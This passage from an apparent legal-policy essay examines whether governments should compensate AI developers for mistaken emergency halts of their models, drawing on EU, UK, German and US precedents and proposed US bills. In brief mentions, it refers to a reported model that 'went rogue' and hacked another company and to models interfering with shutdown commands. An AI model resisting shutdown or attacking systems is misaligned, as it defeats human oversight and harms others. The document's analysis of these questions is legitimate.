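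The Commission appealed. The European Court of Justice's *Advocate General's Opinion in Case C-440/07 P* (2009) summarizes the advice of Dámaso Ruiz-Jarabo, the independent adviser in the case. He reasoned that Schneider had caused the price cut itself, because it had chosen to sign early and could have cancelled for €180 million after the ban was annulled. The Court of Justice removed that part of the award in July 2009. In *European Commission v Schneider Electric SA* (2010), it set the remaining award at €50,000, about three cents for every €1,000 Schneider had claimed.

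In 1999 the European Commission blocked MyTravel, a British holiday company formerly called Airtours, from buying First Choice. The Court of First Instance annulled that decision in 2002 after finding serious faults in the economic analysis, but it refused the company damages in *MyTravel Group plc v Commission of the European Communities* (2008). According to a press release from the European Court of Justice, proving a serious breach is harder than getting a decision annulled because judges have to allow for the complexity of mergers, the deadlines officials work under and their margin of discretion.

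In both cases the judges said they did not want to inhibit the Commission. They reasoned that officials might hold back from regulating mergers in the public interest if every mistake could lead to damages, but they treated this as obvious and cited no study. Still, the court in 2007 thought compensation should follow if the pressures of merger control could not justify or explain a manifest error, as WilmerHale's *Europe's Court of First Instance Rules that Schneider Should Be Partially Compensated* explains. After MyTravel, though, a commentary from Competition Policy International (2008) rated a company's chances of winning damages as very remote, and Mondaq's *The Commission's Liability for Bad Merger Decisions* argued that the Court of Justice had retreated from the 2007 ruling.

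Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 93 it can formally request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act has no clause to compensate the provider if the Commission turns out to be wrong.

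A developer in the basic running example would therefore have almost no chance of compensation. A careful decision based on good evidence breaks no rule, so a court would not reach the question of seriousness, and in *FIAMM* (2008) the Court of Justice declined to recognize a general right to compensation for lawful legislative acts. The developer would do somewhat better against an unreasonable order, but the Commission could point to scientific uncertainty and time pressure, as it did over mergers. Schneider's winning argument would also be weaker, because the AI Act borrows a rule that normally gives companies at least ten working days to respond but lets officials act first in urgent cases, as long as they hear the company as soon as possible afterwards.

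Ruiz-Jarabo's reasoning would weaken the compensation claim of a company that went further than the Commission asked. If the Commission asked a provider to restrict its model in Europe and the provider switched it off worldwide, the shutdown outside Europe would count as the provider's own choice.

### When Congress pays afterwards

The United States has no general rule like Germany's. It has a history of individual rescues instead, mostly for farmers.

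On November 9, 1959, shortly before Thanksgiving, the health secretary, Arthur Flemming, announced that inspectors had found aminotriazole, a weedkiller that had caused thyroid cancer in rats, on some cranberries from Oregon and Washington. He advised people not to buy cranberries unless they knew the berries were clean. Sales collapsed everywhere, although most of the crop turned out to be fine. In 1960 the Eisenhower administration arranged to pay growers several million dollars for berries they had been unable to sell. The growers had no legal claim, and the announcement was only a warning, like the one in *DiMare*, where tomato growers lost their suit. But voters could easily picture the unsold harvest, and the administration faced an election.

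In 1962, because of a laboratory error, the FDA wrongly reported residues of the pesticide heptachlor on spinach grown by the Mizokami brothers in Colorado. Congress passed an act for the brothers alone that let the Court of Claims, a forerunner of today's Court of Federal Claims, hear their case despite sovereign immunity, and the court awarded them compensation in *Mizokami v. United States* (1969). The case is very close to the running example, including the faulty test, but the brothers' compensation depended on getting a bill passed. Congress passed no such act for the Chilean fruit growers or for Seaside Farm.

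The government's error in the Tris case was in how it issued the ban, not in its judgment of the hazard. In the 1970s federal rules required children's sleepwear to resist fire, and many manufacturers complied by treating fabric with a chemical called Tris. Tests then linked Tris to cancer, and in April 1977 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned the treated garments without following the procedures the law required. Manufacturers sued in tort and lost in *Jayvee Brand v. United States* (1983), even though the agency had skipped those steps. President Carter had blocked a bill to pay them in 1978, objecting that taxpayers should not cover business losses from health regulation. Congress passed another in December 1982, and it became law. It set no total but let companies in the supply chain, from producers to retailers, seek compensation for their losses in the Claims Court.

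The danger from Tris was real, so the manufacturers' best argument was that the government had pushed them toward the chemical and then banned it. An AI developer could argue something similar if a regulator required a particular safeguard and later halted the model because of it. Otherwise, Tris is a poor precedent for paying the owner of a safe product. Food companies that lost stock when the government banned cyclamate sweeteners in 1969 also asked Congress for help but never got it.

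The Dairy Indemnity Payment Program, which dates from 1964, replaces this lobbying with a standing rule. If a public agency directs a farmer to take milk off the market because of pesticides, radioactive fallout or other toxic substances, the US Department of Agriculture pays the farmer the milk's fair market value. The farmer must not be to blame; for example, the government must have approved the pesticide when the farmer used it. In 2021, after industrial chemicals called PFAS polluted farms' water, the department extended the payments to cows that had become unsalable for a long time.

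Here too the milk is usually contaminated. The program pays because the farmer did nothing wrong, so nobody has to decide whether the agency overreacted. This avoids a dispute over who was right, like the one that still divides Anthropic and Commerce, but it works only because milk has a market price and officials can easily trace where a chemical came from. Congress has similar standing payments for some pesticides and for poultry.

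Nuclear law looks like a closer match for AI, but it requires compensation only in limited cases. If Congress declares war or a national emergency, section 108 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission suspend licenses, take back nuclear material and operate private reactors. The section requires just compensation for damage caused by taking back the material or running the plant, but it does not mention compensation for a suspended license. If the commission revokes a plant's license but keeps the plant running, section 188 requires the government to pay for using it.

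Section 108 entitles a reactor's owner to payment if the government runs the plant, but not if officials shut it. In March 1979 the commission ordered five reactors to close because of an error in a computer program that had calculated how well their pipes would withstand an earthquake, and the owners received nothing under section 108 for the time the reactors stood idle. The Supreme Court made the same distinction when it required compensation for the seized coal mines but not for the closed gold mines. A bill that copied the clause would compensate a developer if officials ran its model, which they would rarely want to do in an emergency, but not if they simply halted it.

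### The schemes compared

| Scheme | When it pays | Who decides | Who pays | The basic running example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food Safety Act, section 12 (UK) | No court application within three days, or no proof of risk at the hearing | Magistrates on the risk; arbitrator on disputed compensation | The authority, usually a council | Only if the error emerges before the hearing |
| Consumer Protection Act, section 14 (UK) | The goods broke no safety rule and the claimant was not at fault | Arbitrator, if disputed | The authority, usually a council | Yes |
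| Police law (Germany) | The danger was only apparent and the claimant did not cause the appearance | Civil courts | The public body that acted | Yes, mainly for usual earnings |
| EU liability | A sufficiently serious breach directly caused the loss | EU courts | EU budget | No |
| Cranberries, spinach, Tris (US) | The government or Congress agrees afterwards | Officials, or a court under a special act | Federal government | Only with political support |
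| Dairy program (US) | An agency orders milk off the market and the farmer is not to blame | Department of Agriculture | Department of Agriculture | Yes, if Congress copied it for AI |
| Atomic Energy Act, section 108 (US) | The government takes back material or runs the plant | Courts, if disputed | Federal government | No |

Only the Consumer Protection Act and the German rule directly cover cases where a careful official was wrong about the danger, and both require the claimant to show that it was not at fault. That condition would matter a lot for AI, because the developer usually knows more about its model than the regulator does. It would give developers a reason to hand over test results early, but it would also produce disputes like the one over Fable.

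The schemes also differ in whose budget the compensation comes from. A British council that wrongly closes a restaurant pays from the same budget that funds its inspectors. When the FDA raised a false alarm over the Mizokamis' spinach, the compensation came from the Treasury, and only after Congress acted.

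## What AI bills say about compensation, and how a fund could work

On July 23, 2026, members of Congress introduced two bipartisan bills that would let the federal government halt an AI model. Neither would compensate a developer whose halted model turned out to be safe. Representative Ted Lieu's bill would give the halt power to the Department of Homeland Security. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill came days after a leading model went rogue and hacked another AI company. The other bill, from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would give the power to the Commerce Department. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* says its sponsors took it from a 269-page discussion draft that was seven weeks old.

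Some existing AI laws, including New York's RAISE Act and Utah's AI Policy Act, contain no halt power, according to *The Law of Stop* (2026), which tabulates the halt provisions in forty legal instruments. The two federal bills are therefore a good place to look for a compensation clause, and Congress could still add one.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) lets Homeland Security issue an order only after determining that a "covered incident" has already happened. Covered incidents include a model interfering with a lawful instruction to shut it down, and unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million in damage. Anything that happens during structured testing doesn't count. In the running example the regulator acts on a laboratory test, so Homeland Security could not issue that order. The example would fit the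 Act if the order relied instead on a server log that showed the model blocking a shutdown command and later proved corrupt.

The order must be proportionate to the incident. The company has to preserve the model's weights, which spares it the cost of retraining. The company has 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, while the order stays in force. If the department doesn't answer within five days, the request fails automatically. The company can also go directly to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The penalty for disobeying an order is up to $20 million a day, slightly more than the $18 million a day in profit that the halted developer loses under the assumptions used earlier.

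The Kill Switch Act sets no end date for an order and imposes no duty to lift one. If the developer discovers the corrupt log on day 10, its 48 hours will have passed, and it can only go to court or ask the department to reconsider.

A mistake under this bill would still be fairly easy to prove, because the model either blocked the command or didn't, and a corrupt log would settle the question. A compensation clause would be simpler to apply under this bill than under a statute that lets officials act on predictions.

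### The FRONTIER Act

Section 8 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend all or part of a model's development or use based on a prediction. The Secretary would first have to find an "imminent catastrophic risk", which is roughly a foreseeable and material risk that the model will help to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The finding must be in writing, with facts and reasons.

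The Secretary can also issue a provisional order before making that finding, based on a "preliminary determination". The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the Secretary explains in writing why there is no time. A provisional order lasts at most 45 days, the length of the halt in the running example. The developer has ten days to request a hearing, the Secretary then has 30 days to decide, and the order lapses a week after the decision even if the developer loses. If the developer requested a hearing on day 1, the halt would therefore end by day 38 unless Commerce issued a final order. Final orders last 90 days, and the Secretary can renew them on a new finding based on current facts. Commerce can issue a second provisional order against the same activity only if the facts are materially different.

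At the hearing, Commerce has to show that "adequate evidence supports the order". The FRONTIER Act doesn't define that phrase, but federal procurement rules use it for information that supports a reasonable belief. On that reading, the careful regulator in the running example would win its hearing without anyone deciding whether the danger was real.

The duty to lift an order is more useful to the developer. The Secretary must rescind an order if the model would no longer present an imminent catastrophic risk without it, and must answer an application to rescind within 14 days. If the laboratory finds its error on day 10 and the developer applies that day, Commerce must answer by day 24. Rescinding the order that day would shorten the halt by 21 days and save the developer about $1.3 billion in revenue. If Commerce missed the deadline, it would lose the discretionary function exception but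 keep its other defenses.

The bill also bars courts from reviewing provisional orders until Commerce issues a final one. The only exception is for claims that section 8 itself, or the Secretary's authority, violates the Constitution. In the running example, the halt ends on day 45 with no final order, so no court could rule on whether it was lawful. Judge Dyk's remedy for the landlords in *Darby*, asking a court to cancel the order, would be unavailable to the developer during the halt.

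Section 8 does not mention compensation, and it neither waives nor extends the government's immunity. That probably leaves a takings claim available. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* did not mention claims against the government either, and the Supreme Court held that owners could still sue under the Tucker Act because Congress had not clearly withdrawn that remedy. The bill forbids review of provisional orders, and the government might argue that a suit for compensation is such a review. The developer could reply that it accepts the order as valid when it brings a takings claim, as Tabb Lakes had to.

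A developer would be worse off if officials went around section 8. The FRONTIER Act makes that section the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other order on that ground is unenforceable, and the developer can sue for "declaratory or injunctive relief", meaning a ruling that the order is invalid or a command to stop enforcing it. Money is not on the list, and *Darby* would not help, because it excludes acts that Congress has expressly forbidden. A company that received a letter like Lutnick's could get it cancelled much more easily than Anthropic could have in June, but would probably lose its takings claim. (Commerce could avoid the restriction by citing a different ground, such as the risk of diversion to hostile buyers.)

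The bill does grant immunity to the private auditors that the largest developers would have to hire. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), an auditor that thinks a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order. The immunity covers losses from an actual catastrophe but not from a false alarm. A developer halted because of its own auditor's bad test might therefore sue the auditor, probably for breach of contract, although no auditor could pay hundreds of millions of dollars. This would give auditors an incentive not to report, since they would be almost fully immune for missing a danger but could be sued for reporting one that wasn't there.

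### Model bills and a proposed ban

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, has written two model bills for Congress. The 2024 version would let the president declare an AI emergency for up to a year. In *RTFB*, Mowshowitz lists the powers that would follow, including suspending permits, seizing model weights and ordering a general moratorium. Mowshowitz mentions no compensation but skipped the parts of the bill that looked like boilerplate, so the bill may still provide for it. A developer would have a stronger constitutional claim to compensation if the government seized its model weights than if it ordered them switched off.

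The Center for AI Policy's (2025) announcement of the 2025 version lists emergency powers "including provisions for compensating innocent parties", but does not define who counts as innocent. The phrase could cover a developer whose model was safe, as in German police law, or only bystanders, such as the owner of a data center where a dangerous model was running.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw a whole class of AI systems. Like Mugler, the Kansas brewer, developers whose products it banned would have little prospect of compensation under the Constitution. It is unconfirmed whether the bill itself offers them any.

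### Arbitration before a lawsuit

Musser's 2026 article on AI and the Takings Clause proposes that Congress send developers to arbitration before they can sue. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* already worked this way. A company that relied on a rival's test data had to offer to pay for it, and if the two could not agree, an arbitrator set a binding price. The Supreme Court held that Monsanto had to complete that process before suing under the Tucker Act. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Court repeated that Congress can require owners to complete such steps before they bring constitutional claims.

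Arbitration would suit a halted developer because it could be faster than a lawsuit, and an AI model could be obsolete long before a takings case like Rose Acre's ended. The arbitrators could include experts in capability testing, and they could hold hearings in private when the evidence describes how to build a weapon. However, private rulings would give later developers and regulators little guidance.

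In the pesticide scheme, the rival that used the data paid for it. After a halt, the government would pay instead, so Congress would have to consent to that and provide the money.

Arbitration alone would not help the developer in the basic version of the running example. Arbitrators limited to what the Fifth Amendment requires would probably award nothing for a 45-day halt, so Congress would also have to give them a more generous rule to apply.

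### When a fund should pay

A fund should pay when the danger turns out not to have been real. If payment depended on what officials knew, the fund would exclude orders that were reasonable but wrong, where compensation is most needed. Basing payment on whether the danger was real also covers unreasonable orders, without anyone having to examine the official's state of mind.

If an order is unlawful but the model was dangerous, the developer can ask a court to cancel the order, but has no good claim to profits from a model that should have been off anyway. If an order is excessive, the fund should pay only for losses caused by the unnecessary part. Arbitrators would struggle to work out months later what narrower order would have been enough, so it would be sensible to require the developer to have proposed one in writing at the time.

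Proving that a halt order was mistaken would be hard, as it would be under a hindsight rule in takings law. Checking whether the developer changed the model or its safeguards before officials lifted the order is easier than determining whether the model was safe. If the developer changed neither, something was probably wrong with the order. If it had to fix something first, the danger may have been real. The end of the June 2026 controls would not help either side prove its case, because Anthropic introduced a new classifier before the controls ended. In the running example, the model returns unchanged.

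Any fund would also have to exclude developers who hid evidence. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours and would ban knowingly false statements in their published safety reports. A compensation clause could build on those duties by denying payment to a company that withheld a test result officials needed. Denying the whole payment seems too harsh for an honest omission, for which a reduction would be enough.

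### Taxes, a levy or insurance

Taxpayers could pay through the Judgment Fund, the standing appropriation that covers most court judgments against the United States. This follows the reasoning in *Armstrong*, since the public benefits from caution. Congress would have to state that the fund covers arbitrators' awards as well as judgments.

Developers could finance the fund through a levy. The FRONTIER Act would already charge large developers a fee to cover registration costs. Its "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would be a natural group to charge. Congress funds compensation for vaccine injuries with an excise tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease the vaccine prevents. Under the Price-Anderson Act, nuclear operators owe most of their contributions only after a serious accident, so nobody has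 to build up a large fund in advance.

The levy would be small for companies of this size. If one wrong order every four years cost $380 million, the levy would average $95 million a year. Spread over companies with combined revenue of $150 billion, that is about 0.06% of revenue. But with so few companies paying, a halted developer that earned 40% of the group's revenue would fund 40% of its own compensation.

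Private insurance looks less promising for now. Ordinary business-interruption policies usually require physical damage, and American courts mostly rejected claims under them for pandemic closures. An insurer writing a special policy would have only one past halt on which to base its price, and the parties still dispute whether that halt was a mistake. The government could share the risk, as it has shared insurers' losses from terrorism since 2002. The insurance in the Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill, which Mowshowitz welcomed, was a possible condition for a permit. A policy that covers harm a model does to other people would not replace the developer's income during a halt.

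### A sample clause

Congress could add a clause like this to section 8:

A statute could require the United States to pay a developer for its loss if an emergency order restricted a model and the danger described in the order did not exist, whether or not any official was at fault. If the danger existed but a narrower order that the developer proposed in writing would have met it, the United States would pay for the difference. A panel of three arbitrators would presume that the danger did not exist if the order failed to describe it, or if the order ended and the developer had made no change to address it. The Secretary could rebut the presumption with any evidence, including later evidence. In other cases the developer would bear the burden of proof. From the eighth day of the order, the payment would cover 75 percent of lost operating profit and restart costs, up to $10 million a day.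 From the fifteenth day after the developer applied for rescission with evidence that the danger did not exist, it would cover the whole loss, without that limit. A developer that knowingly withheld or falsified information about the danger would receive nothing, and the panel would reduce the payment if the developer's carelessness contributed to the order. The panel would have to decide within 180 days of a claim. The developer could sue for a taking only after that, and the court would deduct any payment already made. The Judgment Fund would pay the award, and the Treasury would then recover it from all very large frontier developers in proportion to their revenue.

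The fund pays nothing for the first week because every business has to put up with a short inspection. The daily limit on payments matters most to big companies. A smaller developer that lost $100,000 of profit a day would never reach it, and would get $2.85 million for a 45-day halt.

In the basic version of the running example, three-quarters of the developer's $18 million daily loss is $13.5 million. This exceeds the $10 million daily limit, so the developer receives $10 million for each of the 38 days from day 8 to day 45.

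| Version of the running example | Payment under the clause |
|---|---|
| Reasonable but wrong | $380 million |
| Unreasonable: the official ignored the engineer's warning | $380 million |
| Unlawful: no written finding, safe model | $380 million |
| Unlawful: no written finding, dangerous model | Nothing |
| Excessive: half the lost profit came from features that were safe, and the developer proposed a narrower order on day 1 | $257 million |
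| Laboratory finds its error on day 10 and the developer applies for rescission that day | $548 million |

The last figure is higher because the full loss of $18 million a day is payable from day 25. This rule makes a slow correction expensive while keeping the original decision comparatively cheap.

If a clause like this had covered the June letter, Anthropic would have started with the presumption in its favor, because Lutnick did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Commerce would then have had to produce the evaluation that Kessler described to Congress, along with any evidence that a Chinese-linked group had used the bypass. Either side might have won. Payment would have started on June 19 and covered at most about 12 days.

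### Objections

One objection is that taxpayers would be insuring some of the richest companies in the world. It is hard to argue that these companies need the help, since the running example's whole $810 million loss would be less than 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue rate in June. This is why paragraph (f) has the Treasury only advance the money, which a levy on companies would repay. Taxpayers would bear the cost if the levy failed, for instance because one of the few companies paying it went bankrupt.

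Other developers may object that the levy makes them pay for an official's mistake about a competitor, but they would gain some of the halted model's customers. They may also be the ones who raise the alarm, and a company that might have to help pay for a false alarm has a reason to check its evidence first.

Developers might also grow careless if they knew the government would cover a halt, but the clause still leaves them a good deal to lose. The developer in the basic version is still $430 million short, before paying its share of the levy, and the clause pays nothing for customers who never return or for a lost lead over rivals. The clause also gives developers a reason to obey. The FRONTIER Act's civil penalty of up to $10 million a day is less than the developer in the running example would lose by complying. The threat of up to ten years in prison for willful violations would be the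 main deterrent, but a company that expects compensation for a mistaken halt has less reason to test the limits of an order.

The presumption is the easiest part to manipulate. A regulator that wanted to avoid paying could insist on some minor change before lifting any order, and most developers would agree in order to get their model back. The arbitrators could ask whether the change was related to the stated danger, but that would reopen the technical dispute that the presumption was meant to avoid. A developer could also refuse an easy fix so that its model came back unchanged, so arbitrators should deduct the losses that a reasonable fix would have prevented. Neither problem seems fatal, but both would make claims slower and less certain than they appear in the table.

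The clause also would not help a company that gave in to pressure before the government issued an order. The Center for American Progress argued that the June controls serve as "an implicit threat for all future frontier AI models". A developer that takes the threat seriously may withdraw its model after a phone call from an official, and would then have no order on which to base a claim. Congress could extend the clause to written requests that mention the power to issue an order. Extending it to every worried phone call would give officials a financial reason to avoid talking to developers, and those conversations are often the quickest way to find out that a test was wrong.

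## Would liability make regulators too reluctant? The argument

The most serious objection to any form of compensation is that officials will wait too long to halt a dangerous model if they or their agency might have to pay. This reluctance is usually called regulatory chill. Judge Stapleton and several European judges raised the worry without offering evidence for it.

The argument, each step of which is open to challenge, is that liability gives officials a reason to delay. If an official halts a safe model, the government owes compensation, which hurts the agency. Officials get little credit for halting a dangerous model, because the attack never happens and nobody can prove that it would have. So an official with uncertain evidence waits for more, and the attack may come first.

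### Whether the agency feels the bill

In the United States, agencies mostly don't pay the judgments against them. Congress used to appropriate money for each judgment after the courts had made it, but in 1956 it created the Judgment Fund, which pays judgments automatically. The fund at first covered only judgments of up to $100,000, but Congress removed that limit in 1977. The fund paid out about $60 billion between 2008 and 2025, according to *Understanding the Judgment Fund*, a guide from the budget watchdog group Taxpayers for Common Sense.

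The Bureau of the Fiscal Service's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that an agency that loses a case does not have to repay the Judgment Fund, except in contract disputes and certain claims such as job discrimination. A takings award over a mistaken halt fits neither exception, so it would not come out of Commerce's budget. The official who signed the order would not pay either.

Congress could deliberately change this. The Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Authority to Restrict Monetary Civil Settlements* (2025) describes an "agency-pays" model, already used for contract disputes, whose supporters say it gives agencies a reason to avoid liability. With emergency halt orders, the worry is that the same incentive would make regulators too reluctant to act.

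Congress could also change it by accident. The Judgment Fund cannot pay if another appropriation is legally available, even one with no money left. Suppose Congress gave Commerce $50 million a year to compensate halted developers. A $380 million award, the amount the sample clause pays in the basic example, would use up that money, and Commerce would have to ask Congress for the other $330 million. The Congressional Research Service's *The Judgment Fund* explains that awards an agency makes without a lawsuit also usually come out of its own budget. The sample clause names the Judgment Fund to avoid this.

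Even an agency that had to pay might not react as a company would. A factory that pays for its pollution has a reason to pollute less because its owners want the profit, but officials don't take home what their agency saves. Some legal scholars therefore argue that governments respond to votes rather than money, so making them pay has effects that are hard to predict and may even be perverse. If taxpayers funded the $380 million award, it would cost them about $2.40 per income tax return, which few voters would notice. The payment would also quiet the company most likely to complain.

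Defenders of government liability reply that paying judgments hurts officials politically, because the money cannot go to programs that voters want. That seems convincing for a city that has to balance its budget, but less so for a federal agency whose judgments come out of an unlimited fund. Even so, a $380 million award for a faulty test would bring the agency embarrassing press coverage.

### Credit, blame and waiting

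Officials do sometimes get credit for preventing a disaster. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, held up approval of the sedative thalidomide, and President Kennedy gave her a medal in 1962. But by then the drug had caused thousands of birth defects abroad, so Americans could see what they had escaped. If a regulator halts an AI model everywhere, there is no country still using it where people could see what harm the halt prevented.

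If Commerce had ignored Amazon's warning in June and an attack had followed, the officials involved would have spent months explaining themselves to Congress. Fear of such blame pushes officials toward halting, and it could easily outweigh their worry about compensation that somebody else pays. Critics of the FDA have long argued that it faces the same pressure with new drugs, because patients harmed by an approved drug are easy to find, while patients harmed by a delay usually don't know it.

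Officials can also avoid paying compensation without delaying action, because warnings and informal requests cost the government nothing. If they feared liability, they might issue fewer orders and rely more on these alternatives. That would be bad for developers' rights, but it wouldn't necessarily make the public less safe.

Some reluctance could also be useful. Stephenson (2008), in *The Price of Public Action*, argues that courts can, and often should, make constitutionally doubtful policies harder for governments to adopt. A government often knows better than a judge how much a policy matters, and the added difficulty leads it to drop measures it has little reason to want. Similarly, a regulator that might have to pay compensation would still order a halt if it had a strong case, but it might not act on an anonymous screenshot.

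### A model with numbers

How much the chill matters depends on how heavily the bill weighs on the agency compared with the harm it prevents. In the running example, the halt costs the developer about $0.8 billion in profit. Suppose a truly dangerous model would do $100 billion of harm if nobody stopped it. The halt is worth its cost, on average, when

chance of danger × $100 billion > $0.8 billion

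so society should halt the model above a 0.8% chance of danger.

The agency does a different sum. Suppose it counts only 1% of the harm it averts, or $1 billion, because officials get so little credit, and that it pays only if the danger proves unreal. If *p* is the chance of danger and *c* is what a mistake costs the agency, it halts the model when

*p* × $1 billion > (1 − *p*) × *c*

which is the same as *p* > *c* ÷ (*c* + $1 billion).

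An agency that had to pay the whole $0.8 billion would halt only above a 44% chance of danger. If it paid 5% of that, or $40 million, the threshold would fall to about 4%. If it paid nothing, it would halt on any suspicion of danger.

Both full compensation and no compensation can lead to expensive mistakes. At a 20% chance of danger, the agency that pays full compensation leaves the model running, which saves $0.8 billion but exposes the public to an expected loss of $20 billion. At a 0.1% chance, the agency that pays nothing halts the model, which costs $0.8 billion and averts an expected $0.1 billion of harm. It would take about 27 such halts to waste as much as the one failure to halt. On these numbers, people who worry that liability would make regulators too reluctant are right that failing to halt is the worse mistake.

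| Agency's share of the payment | Halts above this chance of danger, if it counts 1% of averted harm | The same, if it counts 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44% | 7% |
| 10% | 7% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 4% | 0.4% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 0.08% |
| Nothing | Any suspicion | Any suspicion |

The agency makes the right decision when its share of the payment equals the share of averted harm that it counts. If it counts 1% of the harm, it should bear 1% of the bill, or $8 million. Congress can decide separately what the developer receives and what the agency pays, a point the chill argument tends to omit. Congress could therefore compensate the developer in full and still charge the agency almost nothing.

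The model leaves a lot out, and its percentages are invented. Better evidence comes from what officials did when a payment rule applied to them, as with federal indemnities for banned pesticides and Oregon's Measure 37, which made governments pay for land-use rules or waive them. The model's result also depends heavily on the $100 billion figure. The FRONTIER Act would let Commerce act against a risk of just over $1 billion in damage. Leaving deaths aside, a $0.8 billion halt to prevent that much damage is worth it only if the chance of the damage is above roughly 80%.

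The cost of the halt excludes customers' losses and rivals' gains. The model also assumes that everyone eventually learns whether the danger was real and that a developer with a safe AI model always gets paid, so it probably overstates the compensation bill. The official in the model can only halt the AI model for 45 days or leave it running, while a real official could halt it for a day and rerun the test. The official is also assumed to know the probability of serious harm, but nobody at Commerce could have said on the afternoon of June 12 whether it was 0.5% or 5%.

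The least realistic assumption is probably that a mistake does no harm to an agency that pays no compensation. If the criticism after a wrong order hurts the agency as much as losing $40 million would, it already behaves like the agency in the 5% row, even though it pays nothing. Any payment would then make the agency more reluctant when it is already too reluctant.

### What economists say about paying

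Economists who study takings have mostly worried that officials will regulate too much. *Regulatory Takings* (Miceli and Segerson 2011), a survey of this work, uses "fiscal illusion" to describe a government that counts only the costs in its own budget. If such a government owes no compensation, it ignores the cost to property owners, as in the bottom row of the table.

But compensation changes how owners behave. *The Taking of Land* (Blume, Rubinfeld and Shapiro, 1984) showed that when an owner's investment has no effect on whether the government acts, paying nothing is efficient and full compensation is not. Suppose a developer can spend $100 million on a feature that would earn $120 million, with a 30% chance that a false alarm keeps it off the market permanently. Without compensation, the developer expects to earn $84 million, so it doesn't build the feature. That is the right decision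 if earnings reflect the feature's value to society. With full compensation, the developer gets $120 million whether or not the feature is halted, so it builds it.

A fixed payment avoids this problem, because the developer gets the same amount however much it has spent. The $10 million daily cap in the sample clause has some of this effect for the largest companies. The result also changes if owners can influence the government's decision, as AI developers surely can by testing more or less carefully. Blume and colleagues found that in that case neither full compensation nor no compensation is generally efficient.

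The case for paying anyway treats compensation as insurance. Lawrence Blume and Daniel Rubinfeld argued in a separate 1984 article that people who dislike risk want insurance against regulation but generally can't buy it, so the government should provide it. They thought compensation had to be compulsory, since a government might otherwise refuse to insure property it planned to restrict.

Kaplow (1986), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Transitions*, disagreed. Kaplow saw uncertainty about the government as much like uncertainty about the weather or competitors, which the law normally leaves investors to deal with through the market. In a later paper, Kaplow argued that government relief is inefficient even when private insurance works imperfectly, because relief shields people from some of the effects of what they do. By this reasoning, if false alarms will keep a certain kind of AI model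 switched off 5% of the time, the model is worth less, and its developer should take that into account before building it.

The weak point in this argument is the private insurance market. Masur and Nash, two law professors, concluded that private insurers could not offer adequate cover against changes in the law because they cannot price it. Insurers would have the same trouble pricing AI halts. But the insurance argument does little for the biggest developers either. Their shareholders can spread the risk by owning other companies, so a 45-day halt would give them a bad quarter but not ruin them. A start-up with one model and a few months of cash is much more vulnerable, as are employees whose savings are in its shares. On this reasoning, a fund should favor small developers, as the daily cap does.

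Miceli and Segerson (1994) proposed a rule meant to give both the government and owners the right incentives. The government would pay full compensation if its regulation was inefficient, meaning that it cost more than it was worth, and nothing otherwise. A government that wants to avoid paying would then regulate only when doing so is worthwhile. Owners would expect no compensation for worthwhile regulation, so they would have no reason to overinvest. If everybody behaves sensibly, the government never pays.

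In the model above, this rule works well if courts judge the order by the evidence available at the time. The agency owes nothing for halting when the chance of danger is above 0.8% and must pay compensation when it is below, so its threshold is 0.8% whether it counts 1% of the harm or 10%. But a court would have to decide, months later, whether the chance had been 0.5% or 1%. The rule also gives nothing to the developer in the basic running example, because halting that model was a good decision on the evidence. If courts judged by hindsight instead, the developer would be paid, but an agency that had to find the money itself would again halt only above a 44% chance of danger.

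None of this settles whether the developer deserves the money. *Uncompensated Takings*, an article in the Texas Law Review, criticizes the assumption that compensation is merely government insurance. It argues that justice requires payment to make a forced transfer of ownership legitimate, but not for every burden a new law imposes. A halt order does not transfer ownership, so this argument helps developers less than one might expect.

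### Could payment make officials bolder?

Guaranteed compensation might instead make officials more willing to act. An official who knows that an innocent company will get its money back may feel less guilty about stopping it, and can expect less lobbying and fewer lawsuits. *Optimal Compensation for Regulatory Takings* (Pecorino, 2011) gives this idea some theoretical support. In its model, where one group bears all the costs of a regulation, the best rule always includes some compensation, whichever group the government favors. Compensation discourages a government that doesn't care about the company from regulating too much, and presumably makes one that cares too much more willing to regulate. The result holds only if raising taxes does no economic damage. Otherwise, the best amount of compensation may be zero.

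Recent events suggest that money from outside an agency's budget can embolden it. In 2026 the Trump administration agreed to pay four companies about $1.9 billion from the Judgment Fund to give up offshore wind leases. Taxpayers for Common Sense points out that no one had sued, although the fund is supposed to settle only actual or imminent litigation. Samuel Bagenstos, in the Center for Law and Public Trust's *Patching Up “America’s Deepest Pocket”* (2026), warns that such easy access could encourage a careless administration to waste money. The companies agreed to these deals, so they are quite different from an emergency halt, but officials who had to find $1.9 billion in their own budgets would probably have thought harder.

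Making officials more willing to issue halt orders is useful only if they would otherwise be too reluctant. If the Treasury covers the whole cost of a mistaken halt order, the regulator has little financial reason to prevent one. This is an argument for charging the agency the 1% that the model suggests.

Compensation might also make developers more cooperative. Miceli and Segerson describe how landowners who expect an uncompensated restriction sometimes act before it arrives. For instance, timber owners near colonies of the endangered red-cockaded woodpecker were more likely to cut their trees early. An AI developer that expects an uncompensated halt order could also act early by publishing its model's weights, which no order could then recall.

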